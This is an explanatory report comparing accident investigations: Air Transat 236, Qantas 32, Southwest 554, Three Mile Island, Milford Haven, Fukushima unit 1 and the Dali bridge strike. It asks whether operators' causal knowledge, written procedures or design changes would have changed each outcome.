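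### Air Transat 236 and the missing fuel

On 24 August 2001, an Air Transat Airbus A330 with 306 people aboard was crossing the Atlantic from Toronto to Lisbon when fuel began to leak from its right engine. Mechanics had replaced the engine and fitted parts that did not match, so a hydraulic pipe rubbed against a fuel pipe until the fuel pipe cracked. Portugal's accident investigators published the official report in 2004.

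The first symptoms of the leak were abnormal oil readings. An A330 engine uses its fuel to cool its oil. Because fuel was flowing out of the crack as well as into the engine, more of it than usual passed through the cooler, making the oil unusually cold and its pressure unusually high. The crew noticed these readings about 25 minutes after the leak began, but could not connect them with fuel and suspected they were false.

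Meanwhile, the automatic system was moving fuel forward from a tank in the tail, which helped hide the loss from the right wing. Nearly an hour after the leak began, the crew received a message that the wings no longer held equal amounts of fuel. Pilots correct an imbalance by opening a valve that connects the two sides, so that both engines draw on the fuller one. The crew did this from memory, and fuel from the left wing then flowed to the right engine and out through the crack.

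The crew soon saw that they had much less fuel than planned, but the loss seemed too large to believe, and they suspected a computer error. About ten minutes after opening the valve, they turned towards Lajes in the Azores, a decision that saved everyone aboard. The right engine stopped about half an hour later and the left one 13 minutes after that. The captain glided the aircraft for about 19 minutes and landed at Lajes.

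Pilots can distinguish a fuel leak from an imbalance by comparing the fuel left in the tanks with the fuel loaded minus the fuel burned. If an aircraft took off with 45 tonnes and its engines have burned 25, the tanks should hold 20. If one wing has 12 tonnes and the other 8, the fuel is only unevenly distributed. If one has 10 and the other 2, eight tonnes are missing, and opening the valve may drain more fuel through the leak. The A330's screens showed the pilots the figures for this calculation but not the result.

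If the crew had suspected a leak, knowing how the fuel system was connected would probably have led them to keep the valve closed, which would have kept the left wing's fuel available to the left engine. But the written checklist for a fuel imbalance already cautioned pilots to consider a leak, and the investigators concluded that the crew lost this protection by working from memory. Reading the checklist might have helped this crew as much as a course on the fuel system.

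That verdict depends on the pilots believing the caution when they read it. They had already explained away the oil readings, and they later doubted the fuel gauges. As in the later Dutch experiment with a leaking A330, the main difficulty was accepting that an unlikely fault was real. The Portuguese report also noted that nothing in the cockpit clearly indicated a leak. A warning that compared the fuel used with the fuel remaining would have addressed that directly.

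### Qantas 32 and what still worked

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's 2013 report on Qantas flight 32 is a rare detailed record of a crew handling a failure that no single procedure covered. On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 with 469 people aboard was climbing away from Singapore when an oil pipe cracked in one of its four engines. The oil caught fire, a turbine disc broke loose, and pieces of the disc went through the wing.

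The fragments cut hundreds of wires, damaged the hydraulics and punctured fuel tanks. Many of the resulting alerts came from undamaged equipment that had lost power, fluid or its connection to a computer. The pilots spent about 50 minutes working through the alerts and their checklists while circling within reach of the airport.

The Qantas crew followed most of the on-screen instructions but declined to transfer fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance. They considered what the transfer would do in an aircraft with holes in it, and they no longer trusted the pipes and tanks the fuel would have to pass through. The situation was close to that on Air Transat 236, where fuel was also leaking from one side and there was a procedure for restoring the balance.

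Richard de Crespigny, the captain, later said that the list of failures was growing faster than anyone could understand it, so he began to ask which systems still worked and to build up from those, in his mind, a simple aircraft that he knew how to fly. This made the diagnosis shorter, because the crew needed to know only whether they still had enough lift, control, thrust and braking to land, and not which wire had been cut.

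The same method helped with the landing. The program for calculating landing distance at first gave no answer for an aircraft in this condition. The pilots checked their entries, removed the incorrect assumption that the runway was wet, and got a result that left about 100 metres to spare. Before the approach they tested how the aircraft handled. On the ground, fuel was leaking near very hot brakes and one engine would not shut down. The pilots kept the passengers aboard until fire crews had made the area safer, rather than sending them down the slides into the fuel, and nobody was hurt.

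No one could have written a procedure for this combination of damage, so this case is the strongest evidence for the value of causal knowledge. But the crew also benefited from having nearly two hours, enough spare equipment to keep the aircraft flying, and five pilots in the cockpit, two of them there to check the others' work. Nobody knows whether the fuel transfer would have done serious harm. The account of building up from what worked comes mostly from the captain, who already knew it had succeeded.

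### A protective device that fills the cockpit with smoke

The LEAP-1B, the engine on every 737 MAX, has a load reduction device. If a bird breaks a fan blade, the unbalanced fan can shake the engine and wing violently. The device then disconnects the fan from its supports, as a fuse breaks a circuit. Pilots do not control the device or see it activate.

EASA's *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), a bulletin from Europe's aviation regulator, explains that breaking the connection can also let oil leak into the air flowing through the engine. The oil turns to smoke and enters the cockpit and cabin with the bleed air, the hot compressed air that the aircraft takes from the engine for ventilation. On the MAX, the cockpit gets its air mainly from the left engine and the cabin from both, so a bird strike on the left engine can fill the cockpit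 with smoke and keep the pilots from seeing, while one on the right engine sends smoke only into the cabin.

If a damaged engine slows down enough, a valve closes automatically and smoke stops entering the cockpit. If the engine keeps running, the valve stays open and smoke keeps coming in until the pilots shut the engine down or close off its air supply.

Smoke has entered a Boeing 737 MAX after a bird strike on an engine twice, both times on Southwest Airlines flights. In March 2023, a bird hit the right engine of a MAX leaving Havana, and smoke filled the cabin. On 20 December 2023, flight 554 was climbing through about 1,000 feet after leaving New Orleans when a bird went into the left engine. NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026) describes what the crew experienced. The aircraft shook violently, and the captain called for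 the checklist for an engine fire or severe damage. The first officer had started it when white smoke filled the cockpit, within about five seconds by their estimate. The captain could see nothing beyond the first officer and had trouble reading the instruments.

The pilots put on their masks and went back to the checklist, which includes pulling the engine's fire switch. When the first officer pulled it, the smoke began to clear rapidly. AirlineGeeks' *NTSB Warns of Smoke Risk on Boeing 737 MAX* explains that this happened because the switch also closed the valve that let air from the engine into the aircraft. The pilots landed with all 139 people aboard unhurt.

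There was no fire, and the pilots could follow the checklist without knowing where the smoke came from. Boeing did not send crews its bulletin about the device until two months later. Knowing how oil got into the air supply might have made the pilots quicker or less alarmed, but the procedure was enough by the test used here, because that knowledge would have led them to the same switch.

The order of events helped the pilots, who heard the thump of the bird strike and chose the engine checklist before they saw any smoke. If the thump had been less obvious, they might have started with the smoke checklist, which has to allow for many other sources of smoke. Boeing has since told pilots to begin with the engine checklist when engine trouble and smoke appear together, a one-sentence rule that contains the causal knowledge a crew most needs.

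FAA staff disagreed about whether this was sufficient. According to FlightGlobal, the agency's accident investigators calculated that smoke from the left engine could cut visibility in the cockpit to five inches within 30 seconds. They wanted pilots to take off with at least the left engine's air supply turned off, so that smoke from a bird strike on that engine could not reach the cockpit. The review board with the final say rejected this proposal in November 2024. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports the opposing argument that changing the take-off procedure could add to pilots' workload and create new hazards. Both sides wanted an eventual software fix but disagreed about how much risk to accept until it was ready.

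In June 2025, the NTSB issued five recommendations. Its *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* marks as urgent the recommendation that the FAA ensure airlines tell MAX pilots what happened and what to do. Boeing had already updated its handbook, but the board had spoken to several pilots who might not have been fully aware of the two incidents, according to Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System*. The other recommendations mostly concerned the software that will close the valve automatically when the device activates, and similar engines on other aircraft.

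The software is taking longer than planned. In June 2025, Boeing and the engine's maker, CFM International, expected to have it ready in the first quarter of 2026. The US transport department's inspector general published an audit in April 2026, *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*. AviationPros reports from the audit that the fix should be complete during 2026 and installed across the fleet by mid-2028. Broderick, in *Boeing and CFM Are Closing In On Leap Safety Fix*, adds that the FAA plans to make it mandatory. Until the software is installed, closing the valve still depends partly on pilots.

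The inspector general also found that simulators did not adequately reproduce the device or the smoke. Instructors who include smoke in an exercise usually just announce it. Southwest's captain had discussed stress and surprise in training and still found them the biggest shock of the event. In May 2026, the NTSB therefore asked the FAA to develop training in which pilots cannot see properly. The studies of surprise suggest that such training would help a crew in this kind of emergency more than a longer explanation of the oil system would.

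### Which remedy was missing

The table sorts the cases by what could have changed the outcome, or in the two successes, what produced it.

| Flight | What causal knowledge could do | Could a procedure do the same? | Design or maintenance remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 610 | Explain the intermittent trim and the reason to keep the flaps down | Yes, if it described the intermittent pattern | Make MCAS compare both sensors and limit its force |
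| Ethiopian 302 | Show why to trim and slow down before using the cut-out switches | Yes, with the steps in an explicit order | The same |
| AirAsia 8501 | Show what else the two computers controlled | Yes, a ban on the reset; the recovery needed practice | Replace the unit with the cracked joint |
| Air Transat 236 | Show that opening the valve would feed a leak | Yes, the existing checklist had a caution | Fit a warning for missing fuel |
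| Qantas 32 | Let the crew judge which instructions still made sense | Only in part | Make the engine's oil pipe correctly |
| Southwest 554 | Perhaps make the crew faster | Yes, and it did | Close the valve automatically |

In the two MAX accidents, the most important thing missing was a safer design. A crew should not have to counteract a system that can repeatedly push the nose down based on one sensor's readings. The AirAsia 8501 crew mainly lacked a clear prohibition and practice in recovery, and the Air Transat 236 crew needed to open a checklist they already had. Causal knowledge made the largest difference on Qantas 32, where the crew had it.

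The column on procedures makes them look more useful than they were, because it is easy to write the right procedure after an accident. The Air Transat caution and the checklist that cleared the smoke over New Orleans both existed at the time, but a procedure for intermittent nose-down trim did not. Before October 2018, only someone who knew that MCAS could act on a false reading from a single sensor could have written one. The Lion Air crew had neither the procedure nor this knowledge, though they could have used either.

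Even when a procedure existed, the crew had to judge whether it fit the failure. The Air Transat pilots chose the procedure for a fuel imbalance when they had a leak, while the Qantas pilots rejected a similar one. These crews needed to understand the fuel system only at the level of a block diagram, such as which tanks feed which engine and which pipes might have holes, and did not need to know how a fuel pump works.

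Design changes can remove a decision from the crew or add one. MCAS and the load reduction device were meant to make the aircraft safer or easier to handle, but each created a connection that pilots did not expect. The switch for silencing a false stall warning will spare MAX crews the noise and shaking that wore down the Lion Air pilots, but crews will have to be sure that the warning is false before they use it.

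## What investigations in nuclear power, refining and shipping show

The operators of a reactor, a refinery or a ship's engines depend on instruments for almost everything they know about the inside of pipes and tanks, whereas pilots can also look out of the window and feel the aircraft move. But these operators often have more time than pilots to work out what has gone wrong. They had hours in the accidents at Three Mile Island, Milford Haven and Fukushima, although the crew of the container ship Dali had four minutes.

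### The relief valve at Three Mile Island

The reactor at Three Mile Island heated water to more than 300°C and kept it from boiling by holding it at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The pressuriser, a tall tank connected to the reactor's pipes, controlled that pressure. It held water with steam above it. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve at the top opened automatically and was supposed to close again once the pressure fell.

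At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the pumps supplying feedwater to the steam generators stopped. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically and the relief valve opened, as designed. About ten seconds later the automatic system signalled the valve to close, but it stuck open. Reactor water escaped through it for more than two hours.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a light in the control room went out when the system sent the signal to shut a valve, whether or not the valve had shut. The operators saw the light go out and believed the valve was shut.

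Other readings pointed to the leak. The pipe beyond the valve was unusually hot, but the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to a high temperature there. The escaping water collected in a tank whose gauges showed rising pressure and temperature, but those gauges were behind the main control panel, out of the operators' sight.

In a second fault, closed valves on the backup feedwater supply kept any feedwater from reaching the steam generators for eight minutes. Two lights showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one and the operators missed the other. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes.

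### Why the crew cut the cooling water

About two minutes after the feedwater pumps stopped, the reactor's pressure had fallen so far that emergency pumps automatically began to inject water. Yet the water level in the pressuriser was rising, which the operators took to mean that the whole system had too much water. They had learned in training never to let the pressuriser fill completely, because without its cushion of steam they would lose control of the pressure. Within five minutes of the start of the accident, they had turned off one emergency pump and cut back the other.

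In normal operation, the water level in the pressuriser is a good measure of how much water the system holds, because the rest of the system is full of liquid and any extra water has to go into the pressuriser. The level stops being a good measure once water starts to boil elsewhere. Steam takes up much more space than the water it came from, so it pushes water up into the pressuriser. The open valve at the top also drew water towards it. The level could therefore rise while the reactor was losing water.

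The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself, but they could have inferred the boiling from the water's pressure and temperature. Water at 150 times atmospheric pressure boils at about 342°C. At 90 times atmospheric pressure it boils at about 303°C, and the reactor's water was roughly that hot. To notice this, an operator had to read the pressure and temperature from separate instruments and look up the boiling point.

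An operator who knew that boiling could raise the pressuriser's level would have had good reason to leave the emergency pumps running, even without suspecting the relief valve. The President's Commission agreed that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps on. But it rejected the view that operator error was the fundamental cause, and pointed to what had confused the crew.

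After two hours and 22 minutes, a supervisor who had come in for the next shift closed a backup valve on the same pipe and stopped the leak. By then the top of the core was out of the water, and about half of the core eventually melted. As in the simulator study of nuclear crews, the better explanation came from someone who had not committed to the first one.

A written instruction could also have kept the pumps on, and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, already knew enough to write one. In September 1977, the same kind of relief valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, another plant with one of its reactors. Devanney writes in *A Little Background* that those operators had no direct sign that the valve was open either. According to the news site BTW Media, the pressure fell, the pressuriser's level rose and the operators interrupted the injection, but they then found the leak and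 closed the backup valve before the core was damaged. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox later urged the company to warn its customers against stopping injection too early, but the warning did not reach Three Mile Island before the accident.

BTW Media also reports that the Three Mile Island operators had performed above the national average in the licensing process. The examination evidently did not measure the understanding they needed. Their procedures did not supply that understanding either, unlike the newer ones described earlier.

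### A column that could not empty at Milford Haven

At the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales, a cracking unit broke heavy oil into lighter products, and a row of columns separated them. One column, the debutaniser, boiled off butane and lighter gases. The remaining liquid flowed through a valve at the bottom to the next column.

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm upset several parts of the refinery. Vapour escaped from the safety valves of another unit and lightning set it alight, according to the accident record kept by the European Union's Joint Research Centre. The disturbance interrupted the flow through the cracking unit. As the liquid level in the columns fell, automatic controllers closed the outlet valves to keep some of the liquid in.

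When the flow returned, the debutaniser's outlet valve should have opened again. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), notes that the control system showed the valve as open when it was still shut. Liquid kept entering the column and could not leave, so the column filled and its pressure rose. Its relief valves then discharged into the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas.

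Before gas reaches the flare, it passes through a drum that catches any liquid. The refinery had changed the way it emptied this drum without assessing what might happen in a major upset, and the new arrangement could not remove the liquid fast enough. The drum overflowed into a corroded pipe that was meant for gas, and the pipe broke. About 20 tonnes of oil and gas products escaped and exploded at 1:23 p.m., about five hours after the trouble began. The blast injured 26 people, none of them seriously.

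The operators tried to relieve the high pressure while keeping the unit running. If they had known that the debutaniser's outlet valve was shut, they would have had good reason to stop feeding the column. They could have inferred this from the readings around the valve, because an open valve would have let liquid through to the next column. But each screen showed only part of the plant, and HSE found that none gave the operators the process overview they needed. A mass-balance display of the kind tested on DURESS would have shown far more liquid entering the debutaniser than leaving it.

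The alarms made it harder to search for the cause. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, or about one every two and a half seconds. One was for the high level in the flare drum, the most urgent problem in the refinery, but nothing made it stand out from the rest.

These operators probably didn't need to be taught how a column works. Anyone who runs one knows that it will fill if liquid goes in and none comes out. They lacked a true reading from one valve, or a way to see that the reading was false. They also lacked a firm rule about when to stop. HSE lists the attempts to keep the unit running among the failings. A rule to shut down after a set time outside the limits would have worked whether or not anyone found the stuck valve.

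### A cooling system that closed when it lost power

A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down. At Fukushima Daiichi unit 1, the isolation condenser could remove this heat. Steam from the reactor flowed through pipes in a tank of cool water, condensed and ran back to the reactor under gravity. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the condenser among the systems that can cool a reactor without AC power, so it should have been well suited to a blackout.

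The condenser had two loops, each with four valves. Operators normally kept three of these open and used the fourth to start and stop the flow. A separate circuit in each loop detected broken pipes, which could release radioactive steam outside the reactor's containment. The circuit carried a current from the batteries. If a pipe broke, the current stopped and all four valves closed.

Engineers call this arrangement fail-safe because a fault in the detector also closes the valves and seals the containment. But this meant that losing battery power closed the valves too, just as a broken pipe would have. The condenser needed almost no power to run, but it depended on the batteries through a circuit that had a purpose unrelated to cooling.

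The earthquake struck at 14:46 on 11 March 2011, and the condenser started automatically six minutes later. It cooled the reactor so quickly that the crew stopped it to stay within a limit of 55°C an hour. They then started and stopped one loop three times. At about 15:37, a tsunami flooded the plant and cut off nearly all its electricity, including unit 1's battery supply.

*Accident response at TEPCO's Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, a chapter of the 2011 interim report by the Japanese government's investigation committee, reconstructs what probably happened next. The detector circuit lost its current and the open valves began to close, which takes 20 to 30 seconds. Some closed completely, but those inside the containment seem to have stopped partway because their motors also lost power. The Science Council of Japan (2017) similarly estimated that the valves closed almost completely and that the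 condenser did not work from then on.

### What the crew and the managers believed

When the control panel went dark, nobody on the crew could remember whether they had last opened or closed the valve that started the condenser, and nobody thought of the fail-safe circuit. The emergency procedures did not help because they were written for a crew that could read the instruments and use the panel.

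The crew passed information by telephone to an emergency centre on the site, which shared it with the headquarters of TEPCO, the company that ran the plant. Over the next few hours, several signs suggested that the condenser had stopped:

| Time | Sign | What the crew concluded | What the managers concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16:42 to 16:56 | A gauge briefly worked and showed the reactor's water falling by 60 cm | The condenser might not be working | The fuel could be exposed in an hour, but they did not connect this with the condenser |
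| 17:50 | Radiation was high at the door of the reactor building | It was too dangerous to go in and check the condenser's tank | Nothing about the condenser |
| 18:18 | Some lights came back on and showed two valves closed | The fail-safe circuit had probably closed them, so the crew opened both | The condenser was now running |
| 18:25 | Little steam was coming from the building | The tank might be short of water, so the crew stopped the condenser | They did not learn that the crew had stopped it |
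| 21:19 | A gauge showed water above the fuel | Not recorded | The condenser was still cooling the reactor |

The crew therefore worked out the cause after almost three hours, but only after seeing two lights that indicated it. They then misread the small amount of steam. The tank held enough water for about six hours of cooling, and an inspection in October found it still 65 per cent full. The more likely cause was that the valves inside the containment were almost shut. The crew accepted this explanation later that evening and reopened the valve at about 21:30.

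None of the crew had ever run the condenser before that day. Some had heard from older colleagues that when it was working, steam roared out of two vents on the side of the building. Nobody went to look at the vents, even though the crew had no other reliable way to check whether the condenser was working.

The committee thought the managers had less excuse than the crew, because their job was to assess the information that the crew had no time to analyse. When the crew reported opening a valve that normally stays open, nobody asked why it had been closed. A shift supervisor tried to explain that the condenser had too little water, but the person on the telephone thought this meant only that the crew would refill the tank.

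The committee asked many people at TEPCO what happens to a containment's isolation valves when the power fails. They all said, "I think they will close." People knew the general rule, but in the emergency nobody applied it to the one cooling system they were counting on, which is a clear case of what Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge.

Knowing the correct explanation would probably not have enabled the crew to restart the condenser, because the valves inside the containment needed alternating current and nobody could reach them to turn them by hand. For the same reason, the crew's decision to stop it at 18:25 made little difference. With the correct explanation, though, people would have started sooner on another way to cool the reactor.

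For that alternative, the crew had to lower the reactor's pressure by opening a relief valve, then pump in water from a diesel fire pump or a fire engine. The crew had the fire pump ready by about 17:30, but it could not push water into a reactor at full pressure. They needed 120 volts of batteries to open the relief valve, and the committee found no sign that the managers had tried to collect them that evening. The managers were more worried about unit 2, whose cooling system was in fact working.

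Even if they had diagnosed the failure correctly at once, they would have had little time. The site's engineers estimated that the fuel would start to be exposed at about 18:15, and the radiation at 17:50 suggests that exposure may have already begun by then. It is uncertain whether anyone could have found the batteries, connected them and started pumping in under three hours. But with causal knowledge, the managers would at least have known that unit 1 was their most urgent problem.

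### Two blackouts on the Dali

The container ship Dali left Baltimore shortly after midnight on 26 March 2024. Its generators supplied a high-voltage switchboard, which powered the largest machines. A transformer lowered the voltage for a second switchboard, which powered the lights, the main steering pumps, the engine's cooling pumps and the pump that sent fuel to the generators.

The low-voltage switchboard therefore depended on the generators for power while also powering the pump that supplied their fuel. A brief loss of low-voltage power was harmless only if the pump restarted before the pressure in the fuel line fell too low.

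The NTSB's *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025) traces the first blackout to a loose wire. A label on the wire had kept it from going fully into its connector. At 1:25:00 the wire lost contact, a circuit breaker at the transformer opened and the low-voltage switchboard lost power. The ship was about 3,200 feet from the bridge and moving at nearly nine knots.

Eight seconds later the main engine shut down because its cooling pumps had stopped. Someone on the ship's bridge could have overridden the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm, but the NTSB considered that unrealistic in the dark with so many alarms sounding. The ship then had no thrust from the propeller to help it steer.

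In the engine control room, the crew worked out that the generators were still running and only the low-voltage side was dead. The electrician closed the breakers by hand and restored the power after 58 seconds. But the fuel pump did not restart by itself. The two running generators used up the pressure left in the line and slowed down, and at 1:27:04 the automatic system disconnected them, leaving both switchboards dead.

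A third generator connected within three seconds, and the electrician restored low-voltage power at 1:27:36, this time through the other transformer. An engineer went down to restart the fuel pump and had it running about 20 seconds later. The main engine was still off. At 1:29:09 the Dali hit one of the supports of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers.

Closing the road bridge saved more lives than any other action, and it did not require a diagnosis. The ship's pilot telephoned to request the closure about a minute after the first blackout, without knowing why the power had failed. Police officers stopped the traffic 48 seconds before the ship struck.

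### What the Dali's crew knew

The fuel pump was a flushing pump, meant for cleaning the pipes during maintenance. The ship had proper supply pumps for these generators, which restarted automatically after a blackout. They were installed in pairs so that one could take over from the other. The crew had not used them for months. The crew believed the pipes held old fuel that the ship could not legally burn in some areas and that might contaminate the rest of the system. The previous chief engineer estimated that cleaning the pipes would have taken a few days, and said there had been no time.

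The crew had also experienced this kind of failure the day before. In port on 25 March, a crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake and stalled the only running generator. Another generator took over, but the flushing pump had stopped in the blackout, so the new generator ran short of fuel after about five minutes. The ship lost power again, in the same way as it would near the bridge.

So the engineers had good reason to know how the pump and the generators affected each other. The NTSB did not blame the accident on a lack of training or knowledge in the engine room. It judged the recovery from the first blackout timely but the use of the flushing pump inappropriate.

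If the engineers had remembered to restart the pump, they might have avoided the second blackout. They had 66 seconds between restoring the power and losing it again, and an engineer later took only about 20 seconds to reach the pump and restart it. But they were also trying to find out why the power had failed and how to restore propulsion, and a ship's safety should not depend on its operators remembering one pump in the first minute of a blackout.

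Even without the second blackout, the crew would have had to restart the engine. Its cooling pumps were set to restart at about 1:26:43, which was 45 seconds after the low-voltage power returned. If the power had stayed on, the crew would then have had almost two and a half minutes to restart the engine and steer before the ship reached the bridge, but nobody knows whether this would have been enough.

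The officers steering the ship may have understood less. When the pilot asked shortly after the blackout whether the ship still had steering, the second mate and the helmsman said that it did, although all three steering pumps had lost power. The pilot later ordered full power on the bow thruster, a propeller that pushes the front of the ship sideways. It did not work because its auxiliary pumps had shut down in the first blackout, and it was of little use above five knots anyway. Knowing this sooner would have prevented some confusion but would not have restored the rudder or the engine.

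Causal knowledge could have made the largest difference before the ship left port. Anyone who thought through a blackout in a narrow channel would have seen that the generators could not recover on their own. Synergy, the company that managed the ship, had people who could have worked this out. In January 2024 the previous chief engineer wrote in an email about fuel supplies that the proper pumps were out of use and the generators ran permanently on the flushing line. Synergy's technical manager for the ship received a copy, but told investigators after the accident that they had not known about the practice.

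### Missing knowledge, false readings and accepted risks

The inquiries found three different kinds of problem, and most of the accidents involved more than one:

| Accident | Causal knowledge that people lacked or did not use | Facts the instruments hid | Risk the organisation had accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island | Boiling elsewhere can raise the pressuriser's level | The relief valve's position and the reactor's water level | A leaking relief valve that made warning signs look normal |
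| Milford Haven | Probably none that mattered | The outlet valve's position and the overall flow | A modified flare drum that could not empty quickly |
| Fukushima unit 1 | Losing battery power closes the condenser's valves | Almost everything, once the power failed | Crews who had never run the condenser |
| Dali | Little that mattered in the engine room | The loose wire | A fuel pump that did not restart by itself |

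At Three Mile Island, either better knowledge or a better instrument would probably have prevented the damage. With a light that showed the valve's true position, the crew would have closed the backup valve within minutes. Operators who understood the pressuriser would have kept the water flowing despite the misleading light. Of the four cases, this one most strongly supports the value of causal knowledge, because the crew had the readings and enough time, and needed only to leave the pumps alone.

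Operators can be misled by a false reading even when they understand the process. The operators at Milford Haven could have discovered the stuck valve by reasoning about the flow, but they first had to doubt an instrument they had no reason to distrust, while a new alarm arrived every few seconds. More teaching about columns would have helped them little. Practice in comparing related readings might have helped more, and a display that compared the readings for them might have helped even more.

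The operators at Fukushima had hardly any working instruments, so they needed to reason from what they knew of the design. Causal knowledge should be most valuable in this situation. The crew eventually did reason this way, but they had only fragments of the knowledge they needed and learned some of the rest from the manual that night. The managers had more people and better light but still did not ask whether the system was working, and knowing how a system works is of little use if everyone assumes that it is.

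The Dali case shows that an organisation can leave its operators with a danger they fully understand. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people depart from a safe arrangement, nothing bad happens and the departure becomes the usual way of working. Each chief engineer inherited the flushing pump from the last. It kept the generators running every day, and its one weakness appeared only after a blackout. A course on the ship's fuel system would have taught the engineers nothing new, and they would still have lacked the days they needed to clean the pipes.

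### What the inquiries recommended and what changed

After Three Mile Island, the President's Commission wanted operators to have a fundamental understanding of reactor safety and regular training in diagnosing complex failures, with access to a simulator. It also wanted instruments that showed the actual positions of valves. American plants adopted much of this. The NRC required instruments that directly showed whether relief valves were open, and a meter showing how far the reactor's water was from boiling, so that operators no longer had to look this up. It also required an extra person with an engineering education on each shift to advise the crew on what was happening.

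The industry rewrote its emergency procedures around symptoms and founded an institute to set standards for training. Within a few years, American plants were teaching more causal knowledge, putting more of it on the display and writing more of it into procedures. Making these changes together was sensible after such an accident, but it is impossible to tell from the plants' later safety record which one helped most.

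One of the new displays put the most important readings on a single screen so that operators and managers could quickly see the state of the plant. Japanese plants had a similar system. The tsunami cut off its power at Fukushima, and the committee noted that the managers had trained only for emergencies in which it worked. They had partly relied on the display in place of the skill they needed when it failed.

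HSE's recommendations after Milford Haven focused more on displays and alarms. It asked for screens that gave an overview of the process, with mass balances where appropriate, and for fewer alarms, with the critical ones easy to distinguish. It wanted operators to practise handling upsets under stress and to have clear guidance on when to shut down. Refineries also had to examine the dangers of a modification before making it. In 1999 a British industry association published guidance, since widely used, that operators should get no more than about ten alarms in the first ten minutes of a major upset; the operators at Milford Haven had received more than 25 times as many.

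The committee traced the misjudgement of the condenser at Fukushima to training and education that had never covered several reactors losing all power together. Rules that Japan's new nuclear regulator introduced from July 2013 put much of the emphasis on equipment, such as mobile generators and pumps that can supply a reactor after its own systems fail, and require operators to train with it. A crew can use this equipment before it knows exactly what has failed, but someone still has to decide which reactor needs it first.

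Most of the NTSB's recommendations about the Dali's machinery would take decisions away from the crew. It asked Synergy to ensure that its ships used the proper fuel pumps and that engines like the Dali's did not shut down automatically when the cooling pressure fell. It also wanted crews to keep the transformer breakers in automatic mode. The Dali's were in manual, and neither the builder nor Synergy had made a rule about which mode to use. Automatic mode would have cut the first blackout from 58 seconds to about ten but would not have prevented the second.

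One recommendation does give crews causal knowledge. The Dali's emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect instead of the required 45, probably because a switch did not detect that the flaps over the generator's radiator had opened. The NTSB asked Synergy to tell the crews of similar ships that partly open flaps can delay the generator or stop it from starting. A crew that knows this has a reason to check the flaps before leaving port.

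By the time the NTSB published its report in November 2025, Synergy had told its crews to switch between transformers twice a year, which would give them more chances to find a bad connection. One of its technical managers had also told the crews of several ships to stop relying on the flushing pump. The company had not yet added the instruction about the pump to its written procedures, so the next chief engineer to join one of those ships might still have learned about the pump from the outgoing chief engineer.
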